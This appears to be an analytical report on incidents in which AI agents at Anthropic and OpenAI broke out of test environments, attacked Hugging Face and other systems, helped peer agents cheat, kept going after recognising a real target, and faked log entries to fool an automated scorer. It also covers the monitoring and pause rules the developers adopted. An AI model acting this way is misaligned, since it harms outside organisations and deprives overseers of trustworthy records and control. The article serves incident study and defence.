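Anthropic at first described its three incidents as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. A lot of evidence supports that view. The models had false information about where they were, and nobody had told them which systems were off limits. Anthropic thinks a clearer prompt would probably have kept them off the internet. The OpenAI case also involved familiar security problems, such as shared passwords and warnings that didn't reach the right people. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's analysis told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

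Poor security explains how the agents got out better than it explains what they did next. OpenAI had instructed agents to use only the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, but joined in anyway to help their peers and further the search for a way to cheat. Claude Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that its target was real. In a follow-up letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, presses Anthropic about Mythos 5, which had correctly described the danger and then found reasons to disregard it.

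Anthropic has changed its view. In a later assessment of the incidents, it writes that its pre-release checks had not shown that "misalignment of this severity was present".

Both causes were necessary for the attack on Hugging Face. Without the security flaws, the agents would have stayed inside the test, and without the tendency to cheat, they would have had no reason to use the flaws. A fault tree would join the two with an AND gate, so fixing either one would have prevented this attack. But the two explanations lead to different predictions about future attacks. If the problem was mainly security, well-built sandboxes should end it, whereas if it was mainly the models' tendencies, similar trouble should appear wherever an agent has a nearly impossible task and legitimate access to the internet. AISI's incident and its simulated attacks with GPT-6 Astra both support the second prediction.

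The tendency also depends heavily on the setting. In a new test based on ExploitGym, OpenAI found that its models could be more than 100 times less likely to attack surrounding systems when they ran with the instructions and software it uses in its products. The incident is therefore much stronger evidence of how these models behave in extreme tests than of how they behave for ordinary customers. Some agents on the message board also refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data.

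The incident is even weaker evidence that the models were scheming against people. At least 20% of the agents whose records the investigators examined showed an interest in tampering with those records, and about 7% of the records contained faked entries, all apparently small experiments. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer, not humans. That matters for judging the agents' motives, but faked entries could still mislead a security team that relies on the same records.

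The evidence has its own weaknesses. The investigators had over a thousand very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse most of them. The model made mistakes and sometimes adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was examining. It was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them.

### What the developers changed

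OpenAI restricted access to the research model and paused some of its training. It now requires monitoring of the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all training and testing that involves tools. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also training models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents.

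These changes address several levels of the threat model. The monitoring and isolation change the deployment, while the new training is meant to change propensity. The rule about pausing probably addresses what happened in June most directly, when staff saw the problem and let the test continue, because it puts the burden of justification on those who want to keep going.

Anthropic stopped its cyber tests on 23 July, the day its search found suspicious transcripts. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reports that Anthropic later announced stricter containment, closer monitoring and new rules for outside testers, and moved 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. The company has also added a pre-release test with a misconfigured environment and no permitted solution to the task. This test should detect a repeat of these incidents.

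A written risk assessment can't account for incidents that nobody has noticed. The earliest break-ins happened in April, within the period that Anthropic's August risk report covers, but Anthropic didn't find them until 24 July. The two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed them either. Casar's office argues that nothing in Anthropic's response suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught them.

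According to The Decoder, METR thinks future investigations should establish whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's remedies address the causes. All three questions were outside the scope of the Hugging Face investigation. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, but the three investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices.
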